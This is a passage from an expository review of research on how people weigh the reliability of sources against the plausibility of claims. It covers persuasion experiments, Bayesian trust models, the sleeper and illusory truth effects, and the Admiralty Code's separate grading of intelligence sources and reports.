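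Suppose a hearer judges 66% of honest statements and 58% of lies to be honest. If half of all statements are lies, the hearer is right 54% of the time. If only one in ten is a lie, the hearer is right about 64% of the time, but would be right 90% of the time by believing everything. When lies are that rare, such weak vigilance does more harm than good unless believing a lie is much worse than doubting the truth.

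Michaelian concludes that communication is reliable mainly because most people are honest most of the time. Vigilance adds a little reliability through deliberate scrutiny, which people rarely use but which works well when they do.

Michaelian's argument is convincing about spotting liars from their behaviour, but less so about vigilance in general, because he sets aside vigilance about competence. The typical experiment also shows participants videos of strangers, whose statements they may be unable to check against what they know. Sperber and colleagues already accepted that lies are hard to detect from behaviour, and called for research on how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. Michaelian answers that if people did this, they should detect lies better in close relationships, but studies don't show that they do. But he also mentions that lies tend to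 be less plausible than honest statements, so attending to the content should help a little.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has since argued in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) that people err more towards distrust than gullibility. He says they reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless the source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. He points out that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising nearly always fail to persuade large groups. He grants that some false beliefs spread, but thinks people mostly hold them in a detached way that has little effect on what they do, and that such beliefs can bring social benefits.

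The failure of propaganda shows that people are hard to persuade, not that they are good at telling true from false. Someone who rejected every unwelcome message would resist sound medical advice as well as propaganda. Mercier and Michaelian may also disagree less than they seem to, because people could readily believe strangers about ordinary things and still reject claims that conflict with their own views. The results of Vorms and colleagues are consistent with this.

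### Two routes to persuasion

Persuasion researchers have mostly asked when people attend to the source and when they attend to the message. In their Elaboration Likelihood Model, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that attitudes change by two routes. People think carefully about the arguments on the central route, and rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert, on the peripheral route. The model predicts that people take the central route when they are willing and able to think about the issue.

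Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording proposing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The experimenters varied three things:

- Relevance: the change might come the following year, when it would affect the students, or in ten years, when it wouldn't.
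- Source: the recording drew on a report either by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, or by a class at a local high school.
- Arguments: the strong version cited data, such as rising test scores at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version relied on opinions and examples, such as a friend who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

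The table gives the students' average attitudes to the exam in standardised units, with higher numbers more favourable. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Relevance and arguments | Expert source | High-school class |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

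When the exam could affect the students, strong arguments were about 1.1 units more persuasive than weak ones on average, while the expert source was only about 0.1 units more persuasive than the high-school class. When it couldn't, the difference fell to about 0.3 for argument strength and rose to 0.7 for source expertise. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found the same pattern with magazine advertisements that featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens.

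Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, which distinguishes "systematic" processing of the content from "heuristic" use of simple rules. In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), participants with little at stake were more persuaded by one argument from a likeable speaker than by five from an unlikeable one. Those with more at stake leaned slightly the other way. Petty and colleagues noted that people can count arguments without thinking about them, so they gave every student eight arguments and varied only their quality.

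The study by Petty and colleagues also contains a result that the two-route theory doesn't explain. To check that the students had noticed who wrote the report, the experimenters asked them to rate how qualified the author was, regardless of how they felt about what the author said. The average rating was 6.8 out of 11 among students told that the Carnegie Commission wrote the report, and 5.7 among those told that a high-school class did. The average was 7.6 among students who heard strong arguments and 4.9 among those who heard weak ones, so the arguments affected the ratings more than twice as much as the description of the author did. Petty and colleagues mentioned this only in passing, but it is good evidence that people judge a source by its message.

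### Whether source and argument add or interact

People can use both the source and the argument, although the two-route theories can easily give the impression that they use only one. In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, an early critique, Stiff preferred a model based on how much mental capacity a person has available. Later versions of the Elaboration Likelihood Model give the source more roles. It can influence how long people think about a message, or count as evidence in itself, as when an attractive person recommends a beauty product. Petty and Duane Wegener held that when the source counts as evidence, it adds to the effect of the other information. Chaiken's theory allows the source and the argument to interact.

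Bayesian models predict that source reliability and evidence strength interact. To see why, suppose a hearer starts out undecided about a claim. Seeing weak evidence directly would make the hearer 60% confident in the claim, and seeing strong evidence would make them 90% confident. Instead, the hearer gets the evidence from a source's report. An unreliable source makes up its report, which is as likely to favour the claim as to oppose it.

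| | Belief after weak evidence | Belief after strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance that the source is reliable | 59% | 86% |
| 30% chance that the source is reliable | 53% | 62% |

Better evidence adds 27 percentage points when it comes from the more reliable source but only 9 when it comes from the other. If the effects of source and evidence were additive, it would add the same amount for both sources.

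Hahn and colleagues looked for this pattern with the dialogues in which Dave says a drug is safe. They asked 97 sixth-form students how convinced the listener should be by dialogues on this and three other topics. A better source and more evidence each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects.

Their energy-drink experiment produced a different interaction. As with the scientific tests, the source made no clear difference when the advertisement gave silly reasons, such as the drink's bubbles. But when the advertisement relied on praise from athletes, that praise changed people's beliefs more if it came from the consumer watchdog than from the spam email. Hahn and colleagues find this compatible with their account because extra support changes a belief most when it is near the middle of the scale and less as it approaches certainty. But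 because their account can accommodate either pattern, this is not a very demanding test of it. The experiments are better evidence against simple addition than for any particular formula.

### The Collins experiments

These experiments varied the source and the argument and measured belief in the claim. Collins and colleagues also measured how claims affected trust in the source, using the claims about coughs and similar ones. Another claim was about a prestigious nightclub, which the American version placed in either Manhattan (expected) or Des Moines, Iowa (unexpected).

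In Experiment 1a, 99 people rated how convincing each claim was from 0 to 10, then learned who had made it and rated it again. In Experiment 1b, 131 people rated the reliability of each source, then heard its claim and rated the source again. Most of these participants came from Lund University in Sweden. Experiments 2a and 2b repeated the two experiments with 79 people each from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The table shows the estimated average change in each rating.

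| | First experiments | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a claim, after learning it came from a reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in a claim, after learning it came from an unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Perceived reliability, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Perceived reliability, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The replication confirmed the first three results but was inconclusive on the last. The average change in trust had a 95% probability of lying between a fall of 0.64 and a rise of 0.22, so unexpected claims might have lowered trust or had no effect. One possible reason is that the replication's Mechanical Turk participants didn't find the "unexpected" claims very unexpected. Before hearing about any source, they rated the claims 4.31 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.96 in the first experiment.

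Asking people to rate a source might itself make them think about its reliability, so the 416 participants in Experiment 3 rated only the source's final claim. In one item, participants imagined overhearing Michael, the nurse, recommend either fluids or valium for a cough. Michael then told them that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. A third group read only this second claim. Other items worked the same way.

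Participants rated the second claim 0.64 points higher when the source's first claim was expected than when it was unexpected. Relative to the third group, an expected first claim raised the rating by only 0.09, which could easily be chance. An unexpected one lowered it by 0.56, which suggests a real effect but fell short of the researchers' standard for a firm conclusion. People therefore seem to carry an impression of the source from one claim to the next without prompting, and in this experiment a surprising claim seemed to damage that impression more than an unsurprising one improved it.

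Collins and colleagues argue that the two-route theories do not easily explain this. The scenarios had no personal importance, so the theories predict that participants would rely on simple cues about the source. Instead, participants judged the source by what it said and then used that judgement to assess its next claim. A defender of the theories could reply that rating claims in an experiment makes people think harder than they otherwise would, even about topics that don't matter to them, such as nightclubs.

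### How closely people match the models

The changes in trust that Collins and colleagues found mostly fit both Bayesian models. Their results on unreliable sources could help distinguish the models, because only the Olsson–Angere model allows for anti-reliable sources. In both relevant experiments, an unreliable source lowered belief in the claim, which Collins and colleagues take as support for the Olsson–Angere model.

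Another possible explanation is that participants gave each claim some credit as an ordinary assertion when they first rated it with no source attached. Someone who has no opinion about a claim, but assumes that an unnamed speaker is right 66% of the time, would start at 66% confidence. If they then learned that the speaker's word was useless, their confidence would fall to 50%, even though they did not treat the speaker's word as evidence against the claim. To rule this out, an experiment would have to measure people's opinions before they see anyone assert the claim.

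Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, tested the Bovens–Hartmann model more directly. They asked 100 people about two predictions, that the UK stock market would crash within six months and that Norway's salmon population would grow over five years. Participants then read statements from three experts, one at a time, who were each completely certain that the event would happen. After each statement, they rated the event's probability and the reliability of every expert so far.

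Participants' trust changed roughly as the model predicts. They trusted the economists less after the first one forecast a crash, which they thought unlikely, but their trust recovered as the others agreed. It recovered even for the first economist, who had said nothing more. Someone who revises their trust in a source when their belief in its claim changes would do the same. Trust in the biologists, whose forecast was already plausible, hardly changed.

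Participants' belief in a crash rose less than the model predicts. On average, they began by giving the crash a probability of 0.29 and the economists a reliability of 0.64, and they ended at 0.65 for the crash. With those starting averages and three independent experts, the model gives a final probability of about 0.97 if an unreliable economist would forecast a crash half the time, and about 0.90 if an unreliable economist would always forecast one. Participants may have suspected that the economists weren't independent, or thought that even a reliable economist can be wrong about the stock market, which the model doesn't allow. Madsen and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and claim support only for the direction of the changes.

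People often revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. They did so in older experiments, where they watched an experimenter draw coloured chips from a bag and estimated which of several mixtures it contained. Hahn and colleagues suggest that some participants may reasonably have doubted the experimenter, who had often fixed the supposedly random draws in advance. Such doubt could make people look less Bayesian than they are, but unless researchers measure it separately, they can easily use it to explain away a poor fit between Bayes' rule and the data.

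### Expertise and honesty

Most of these experiments don't show how much people care about a source's expertise and how much about its honesty. Petty and colleagues varied only expertise. Collins and colleagues compared sources such as a nurse and a drug addict, who may seem to differ in both.

Madsen and colleagues describe a model that Adam Harris and others tested in 2015, in which a source's expertise and honesty are separate. The hearer considers each combination of expert or inexpert and honest or dishonest, and weights it by how likely it seems. Madsen and colleagues report that the model describes fairly well how people respond to sources who differ in reliability. That supports treating expertise and honesty as separate, but it doesn't establish which matters more to people.

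There may be no general answer, because the value of expertise depends on honesty. Suppose one source's beliefs are right 90% of the time and another's 60%, and that when sources are dishonest, they say the opposite of what they believe.

| How often the source is honest | Statements true, if beliefs are right 90% of the time | Statements true, if beliefs are right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
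| Always | 90% | 60% |
| Half the time | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter of the time | 30% | 45% |

Expertise makes an honest source much more useful, makes no difference in one that lies half the time, and makes one that usually lies more misleading. An experiment that varies expertise while the source seems honest will therefore find that expertise matters a lot, while one that uses a salesman of doubtful honesty may find that it hardly matters. To measure how people weigh honesty and expertise, researchers would have to vary both widely and ask participants how honest and expert each source seemed.

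## Forgetting where a claim came from

Most experiments in the last section measured belief within minutes, while participants still knew who had made the claim. People often come back to a claim weeks later, when they may remember it but not who made it. How much harm forgetting the source does depends on what they stored in memory.

Suppose someone with no opinion about a claim hears it from a source whose word is worthless, and so stays 50% confident. If she stores that level of confidence, she can safely forget the source, because she has already taken its unreliability into account. She will have a problem only if she learns something new about the source, since she won't know which of her beliefs came from it. But if she stores the claim itself and decides how much to believe it when the subject next comes up, she needs to remember the source too. Source tracking means keeping a record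 of where claims came from and which reports share an origin.

A hearer who has forgotten who made a claim can only treat it as if it came from an average source. Suppose half the claims she hears come from sources that are right 80% of the time, and half from worthless sources that assert a claim half the time whether or not it is true. On average, her sources assert true claims with probability 0.65 and false ones with probability 0.35, so she should be 65% confident. If she had remembered the source, she would have been 80% confident in a claim from a good source and 50% confident in one from a worthless source. Forgetting therefore raises her confidence in claims from worthless sources and lowers it in claims from good ones, even though she reasons correctly from what she remembers.

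### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, looked for this kind of drift among history students at Yale. Each student read a booklet of four short articles, on antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. In some booklets, the named source of the submarine article was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. In others, it was the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

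The students gave their opinions five days before reading the articles, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. To disguise the purpose, the experimenters presented the first questionnaire as a national opinion survey. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings to analyse. The table shows the net change in opinion, the percentage of readings that moved a student towards the article's position minus the percentage that moved one away.

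| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net change immediately after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Further change over four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |
| Net change after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |

At first, the trusted sources were more than three times as persuasive, but four weeks later they had no advantage. The students learned the facts in the articles equally well from both kinds of source and forgot them at about the same rate, so distrust had affected only whether they accepted the conclusions.

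After four weeks, about 63% of the students could still name the sources, whether they trusted them or not, so forgetting the sources doesn't seem to explain the result. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still knew who had written each article but no longer thought of it when the topic came up. A student asked about atomic submarines would remember the arguments but not think of *Pravda* unless somebody mentioned it.

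### Whether the sleeper effect is real

A "sleeper effect" is a delayed rise in the influence of a message that people at first discounted. Hovland and two colleagues coined the term in 1949, after finding that an army propaganda film changed some of the soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, tried seven times to produce the effect, with 656 participants in all. Their messages attacked the wide use of penicillin or routine medical check-ups, or recommended huge doses of vitamin C. In the first two experiments, the distrusted source was a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine. In the later ones, the experimenters instead warned participants that the content was not necessarily factual. Ten to fourteen days later, agreement with the distrusted messages had hardly changed. The experiments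 had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on the 15-point scale.

Gillig and Greenwald also found that no earlier study that varied the source had reported a statistically significant rise in the distrusted source's influence. The gap between trusted and distrusted sources closed over time, but mainly because the trusted sources lost influence. Capon and Hulbert (1973) had already reviewed the research in *The Sleeper Effect* and concluded that the effect appeared only under restrictive conditions.

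Greenwald later helped find some of those conditions. In 17 experiments that Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues published in 1988, the effect appeared mostly when participants learned the reason for doubt after reading the message rather than before.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined 72 sets of data, including 12 of those experiments, in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*. They measured changes in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

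| What participants received | Change in agreement over time |
|---|---|
| A message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| A message with a reason to doubt it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |
| A message, then a reason to doubt it, with participants able and motivated to think about it | about +0.25 |

On average, people who read a doubted message moved no further toward its position over time than people who had read nothing. A genuine rise in agreement appeared only in the last row, and only if the message would have been convincing on its own and the reason for doubt was strong enough to suppress its effect at first. The order probably matters because readers who already distrust a source may never take in its arguments.

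The change also depended on why readers doubted the message. Agreement rose by 0.22 when a note had told them the message was false, but by only 0.02 when the message came from a distrusted source. Even when the source's name came last, the rise was 0.09, which was within the margin of error of zero. The typical experiment had only 27 people in the doubting group, and most of the comparisons are between different studies, so none of these figures is very reliable. There is fair evidence that a convincing message can regain its influence after a disclaimer, but little evidence that a distrusted speaker becomes more persuasive with time.

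The evidence that the gap closes is much stronger. In the example of the forgetful hearer, belief in claims from good and bad sources moved equally far towards the middle. Real hearers also forget some of the arguments, which weakens both kinds of message. For a distrusted source, this can cancel the increase in belief that comes from forgetting the source. For a trusted source, both kinds of forgetting reduce belief.

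Some of the evidence also supports the memory explanation. In the 11 datasets that recorded how many participants remembered the reason for doubt, agreement rose less where more of them did. In a 1953 experiment that Kumkale and Albarracín include, agreement with a distrusted source fell by 0.21 if the experimenters reminded participants of the source before the final test, and rose by 0.11 if they didn't. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between them is in the direction Hovland and Weiss would expect.

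### How people work out where a memory came from

People can also remember the wrong source. In 1993 the psychologists Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay proposed that memories don't usually carry a label of their source. People infer the source from the memory's qualities, such as how much they can picture or hear, whether it includes a time and place, and what they remember thinking. Johnson and her colleagues called this "source monitoring". It is usually quick and accurate, because events people saw tend to leave more visual detail than events they imagined or heard about.

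These errors follow from how people work out where a claim came from. A vivid description of an event can leave a memory that seems like an eyewitness's. Two similar speakers are easier to confuse than two very different ones. People may also guess a likely source, and credit a sensible remark about medicine to the doctor they met that day instead of the salesman who made it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, describes the first error, in which people confuse what others told them with what they observed, as the typical failure.

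Misremembering the source of a claim is worse than forgetting the source. A hearer who forgets can still allow for the possibility that the source was a poor one, but one who remembers a rumour as something she saw will see no need to. And if hearers attribute plausible claims to reliable speakers, those speakers' reputations will rise because of things they never said.

*Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Law on source memory. Participants read short marketing claims, some from a consumer report and some from a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later, they judged the same claims, mixed with new ones, without seeing the sources. They believed the consumer report's claims more than the commercial's only if they remembered which source each claim came from. When they had forgotten, they rated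 the commercial's claims higher than the new ones. Simply having seen a claim before seems to have made it more credible.

### Repetition

Psychologists call this second effect the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a paper on repeated opinions, describes an early experiment by Hasher and colleagues. Participants judged statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", then judged a mix of old and new statements two and four weeks later. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether true or false. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed participants trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising.

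The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (2025) points out that relying on ease can be sensible. People who choose reliable friends and newspapers will hear more truths than falsehoods, so a familiar claim is more likely to be true than an unfamiliar one. Advertisers can exploit the habit by repeating misleading claims.

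*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The table gives its estimates of how much repetition raised belief, again in standard deviations.

| Studies | Effect of repetition |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| Participants simply read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 |
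| Participants judged the statements' truth at first | 0.10 |
| Nothing indicated whether statements were true | 0.43 |
| Something indicated that statements were true | 0.70 |
| Something indicated that statements were false | −0.18 |

The effect is modest but much better supported than the sleeper effect. Ye and colleagues found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing, and the overall figure of 0.37 allows for this. They had some concerns about the methods of 139 of the studies, mostly because researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, but the results of those studies didn't differ significantly from the others.

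Remembering that a claim came from a poor source usually helps less than the last row might suggest. In an exploratory analysis of 16 results, Ye and colleagues found that cues about an unreliable source strongly reversed the effect, to −0.73. But their example of such a cue is that every statement in a woman's voice is false, so a listener who remembers the voice can work out that the statement is false. Most poor sources, such as television commercials, also make many true claims, so remembering the source is much less useful for judging any one of them.

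Nadarevic and colleagues tested sources that differed in credibility, but none was always right or always wrong. They showed the source again when participants judged each statement, so nobody had to remember it. Participants believed credible sources more, but repetition raised belief about equally for good and poor sources. Repetition can therefore make a claim more believable even when people know its source is poor. A careful person would not believe a claim more because the same source repeated it, since the repetition adds no new evidence.

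Forgetting the source doesn't seem to be the main cause of the effect. *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021) explains that if it were, the effect should grow as people forget. The studies that Ye and colleagues collected show no sign of this growth. The average estimate was 0.46 when people were tested immediately and 0.25 when they were tested more than a week later, though these averages don't adjust for other differences between the studies.

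General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference either. Asking people to judge each statement when they first saw it worked much better, perhaps because it made them compare the statement with what they already knew.

*Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports four experiments, and its title indicates that repeating claims may even make their source seem more credible. When hearers trust a source more because its claims feel familiar, that added trust comes from the source's own repetition rather than from independent evidence that it is reliable.

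### Claims that outlast their retraction

The "continued influence effect" is people's tendency to keep using a claim after someone has withdrawn or corrected it. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes a standard experiment by Johnson and Seifert, in which participants read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report implies that carelessness caused the fire, and a later one corrects this. When participants answer questions about the fire, many still rely on the original explanation, including some who show that they remember the correction.

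Some continued influence is reasonable. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a company polluted a river. A source that is right 80% of the time says it did, which raises the probability to 50%. Another source, which is right only 66% of the time, then denies it. The probability should fall to 34%, still well above the 20% estimate of someone who heard neither report. An experimenter who compared the two groups would find continued influence, although nobody had made a mistake. This doesn't justify still reasoning from the original claim after fully accepting the correction.

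Psychologists have two main explanations for why claims continue to influence people after being corrected. One is that people remember both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind more easily. The other is that people build a mental picture of what happened and never fully revise it, especially if removing the claim would leave the event without a cause. Corrections work better when they supply another cause.

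Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested the second explanation on 435 people. Participants read that a company's toxic waste had forced a waterworks to close, and then that no evidence incriminated the company. Each statement came from either a credible journalist or a blogger with little credibility. When participants learned how credible a source was just before reading its statement, a credible source for the original claim made the claim more persistent, and a credible source for the correction made it less persistent. When they learned this only afterwards, neither source's credibility made a difference, even though participants knew about it before the final questions.

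So a hearer can fail to discount a claim without forgetting anything, because they learned about the source too late. This may also explain why Kumkale and Albarracín found so little of a sleeper effect when distrusted sources were named last, since readers who never discounted the message had no discount that could fade. An explicit note that the message is false is harder to ignore.

Two earlier meta-analyses that Hey and colleagues cite support the continued influence effect, but it varies a good deal with the material. *Did he or didn’t he?* (2025) found mixed evidence for it in three experiments on retracted claims about a man's character, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. An experiment in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) found no such effect, possibly because even participants who had never read the false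 explanation found it plausible. Corrections in that paper became less effective after a week, but they didn't make people believe the false claim more. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) similarly found that warnings on fake news helped only briefly.

Experiments by Guillory and Geraci suggested that a corrector's honesty may matter more than expertise. But this may depend on who makes the correction. If a company's own chemist denies that it polluted the river, readers will hardly doubt that the chemist knows the facts, so their belief will depend mostly on whether they think the chemist is honest. If a neutral bystander makes the denial, readers have less reason to suspect a lie and more reason to ask how the bystander would know.

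## Grading sources and claims separately in intelligence and news

Intelligence services routinely record where a claim came from, so nobody has to remember it, and many also grade the source and the claim separately. The best-known grading system is the Admiralty Code, which the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. Organisations that rate news, by contrast, mostly grade the whole outlet and leave readers to judge each story.

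### A letter and a number

An officer using the code gives the source a letter and the report a number. The table condenses the definitions in Icard's (2024) *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*.

| Letter | Source | Number | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, and a history of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources, and consistent with other information |
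| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, but mostly valid information in the past | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: doubts, but some valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, and agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, but some valid information in the past | 4 | Doubtfully true: unconfirmed but possible, with no other information on the subject |
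| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: unconfirmed, and other information contradicts it |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter grade in the first half of the table can reflect doubts about a source's authenticity, trustworthiness or competence, so it covers both honesty and competence. It also depends on the source's record, so grading is a form of outcome-based updating. A new source has to get an F because it has no record. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) notes that an F doesn't necessarily mean the source can't be trusted.

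Suppose an analyst receives two reports about a bridge. In the first, an agent who has been right for years says the army has blown it up, but everything else the analyst has seen suggests that traffic is still crossing, so the report is graded A5. In the second, a man with a history of selling invented stories says the army has closed the bridge to civilians. Two people who don't know him or each other say the same, so his report is graded E1.

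An officer who could give only one grade might rate both reports somewhere in the middle, but the analyst should respond to them differently. The A5 is worth a call to the agent, to ask how he knows and whether something has just changed. The analyst can believe the E1 because the other two witnesses confirm it, but should still doubt the man's next story. Separate grades also make the file easier to correct. If the agent turns out to be working for the other side, the analyst can find his reports and lower his grade without reconsidering the evidence from elsewhere.

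NATO doctrine requires officers to judge reliability and credibility "independently of each other". The Bayesian models suggest a good reason for this. An officer who thinks a report is improbable may give it a 5 and also lower the source's letter grade for the same reason. A reader who then combines the two grades will count one doubt twice, a mistake Hsiaw and Cheng call pre-screening.

The number reflects plausibility, but the top grade also depends on whether other sources confirm the claim. An ordinary claim that fits everything the officer knows gets no better than a 2 until another source confirms it, and a strange claim can get a 1 if enough other sources confirm it. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked what an officer should do when a few sources confirm one another by all reporting something highly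 improbable. The definitions don't settle this, but they do require the confirming sources to be independent, since a second source who merely repeats the first confirms nothing.

The lower grades are also a little odd. "Doubtfully true" sounds like a judgement against the report, but its definition requires only that the claim be possible and that there be no other information. Such a claim is hard to distinguish from one that can't be judged, which should be graded 6.

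### How officers assign the grades

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace examined the grades on reports from a US Army field exercise. Icard gives their results for the 695 reports that had both a letter and a number:

- Officers gave 608 reports, or 87%, matching grades: A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6.
- They gave 518 reports, about three quarters of the total, a B2.
- They never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations, including A5 and E1.

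So the officers never assigned the two combinations that best show why the code has separate grades. This doesn't prove they broke the rule to judge the grades independently. Reliable sources make more true reports, and true reports are easier to confirm, so good letters should often go with good numbers even if officers judge each separately. But if they did, an exact match in nearly nine cases out of ten would be surprising. B2 is also a safe grade to give, because it lets an officer recommend a report without quite vouching for it.

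A follow-up by Baker and Mace suggests that officers found the number harder to assign. Students on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's official answer about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% of the time on the number. Giving them a flow chart of simple questions didn't help.

### How readers interpret them

Samet studied the officers who read the grades. His participants were 37 Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the code before. They completed the main tasks twice, two weeks apart.

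In one task, the captains imagined that the enemy was certain to attack one of two camps. One report named camp X and another named camp Y, and the captains had to pick the likelier target from the grades alone. In each of 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number, such as A3 against C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain favoured the better letter in most pairs in both sessions.

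In another task, they gave the probability that a report with each combination of grades was true. These are some of the averages.

| Report's number | Source A | Source C | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Moving from 1 to 5 lowered the probability by 0.61 on average, while moving from A to E lowered it by 0.28. A drop of two letters therefore lowered it about as much as a drop of one number.

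The captains had good reason to give the number a lot of weight, because it directly concerns whether the report is true, but they seem to have given too little weight to a good letter. When Samet showed them only one grade, they gave an average probability of 0.86 for an A, 0.18 for an E, 0.93 for a 1 and 0.21 for a 5. If the two grades are independent evidence and the claim starts at even odds, the odds for A5 are (0.86/0.14) × (0.21/0.79), or about 1.6, which is a probability of 0.62. The same calculation for E1 gives 0.74. The captains gave 0.75 for E1 but only 0.38 for A5. A different starting probability would move both calculated figures in the same direction, so it couldn't make both match the captains' answers.

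The captains mostly agreed on how to rank the combinations, but not on what the words meant. Individual answers for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. An officer may write C3 to mean that a report is probably wrong but worth checking, while a reader may take it to mean that the report has a four in five chance of being true.

Samet also asked what the captains would expect if a computer fault had deleted one of the two grades. Ten answered as the manual implies they should, treating the grades as independent. The other 27 expected the grades to match, which is certainly a good guess about how officers fill in the form. Samet considers their answer quite reasonable, since a source's record is the best guide to a report when nothing else is known about it.

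The captains were fairly consistent when they repeated a task. The share of pairs in which each captain chose the rating with the better number correlated at 0.74 between the two sessions. They were less consistent between tasks. A captain who picked A3 over C1 should also have given A3 the higher probability, but *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two answers conflicted or the probabilities were equal in a third of cases.

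### When the grades conflict

Kelly and colleagues ran similar tests on 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and on 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Participants saw only combinations of grades, with no reports. They rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those grades would be, and said how likely they would be to use it in their analysis.

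Better letter grades for the source and better number grades for the claim raised the ratings by similar amounts. The number grade had a larger effect when the source was reliable, as Bayesian models predict.

The clearest test of the two grades' relative weight is to compare opposite ratings, such as E1 and A5. The analysts judged an E1 somewhat more likely to be accurate than an A5, but found no clear difference between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. The public's accuracy ratings showed no clear difference for any of the three pairs. This preference for the number is much weaker than the one Samet found. One possible reason is that the top grade was labelled "confirmed by other sources" for his captains, but "completely credible" in the recent version. The old label indicates that there is more evidence, whereas the new one could be taken as somebody's opinion. Samet's captains also had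 a story about an attack to consider, and Kelly and colleagues suggest that such context may matter.

Trustworthiness ratings followed the letter instead. The analysts rated A5 as more trustworthy than E1 and also favored the better source in the other two pairs, although the question was about the information, not the source. So the wording of a question can determine which grade people rely on, and "Do you trust this report?" may get a different answer from "Is it true?" Accuracy seemed to matter most in deciding whether to use a report. Analysts' accuracy ratings predicted how likely they were to use it whatever its grades were, and their trustworthiness ratings did not clearly improve the prediction.

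Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu reported in 2023 that analysts gave steadier answers when the two grades agreed. They asked small groups of analysts to judge the same combinations twice, and answers to A5 and E1 changed more than answers to A1 and E5. But people rate A1 and E5 near the ends of the scale, where answers have less room to vary, which could also explain the difference.

Kelly and colleagues therefore used a measure of inconsistency that doesn't favour extreme answers, and the pattern changed. Both analysts and the public were most consistent when the grades differed moderately, as in A3 or C1. Analysts were least consistent when the grades matched. Reanalysing the 2023 data with this measure also removed the original result. A fairer comparison is between the conflicting grades A5 or E1 and C3, whose grades match but sit in the middle of the scale. Analysts were significantly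 more consistent on C3 than on E1, but not significantly more consistent than on A5. It is still unclear whether conflicting grades make people less consistent, and the earlier finding may have come largely from how it was scored.

### Proposals for reform

Some of the code's problems would be simple to fix. Numbers would be less ambiguous than phrases such as "fairly reliable". Samet suggests keeping a separate record for each subject a source reports on, which would allow for an agent who knows a lot about shipping but little about politics.

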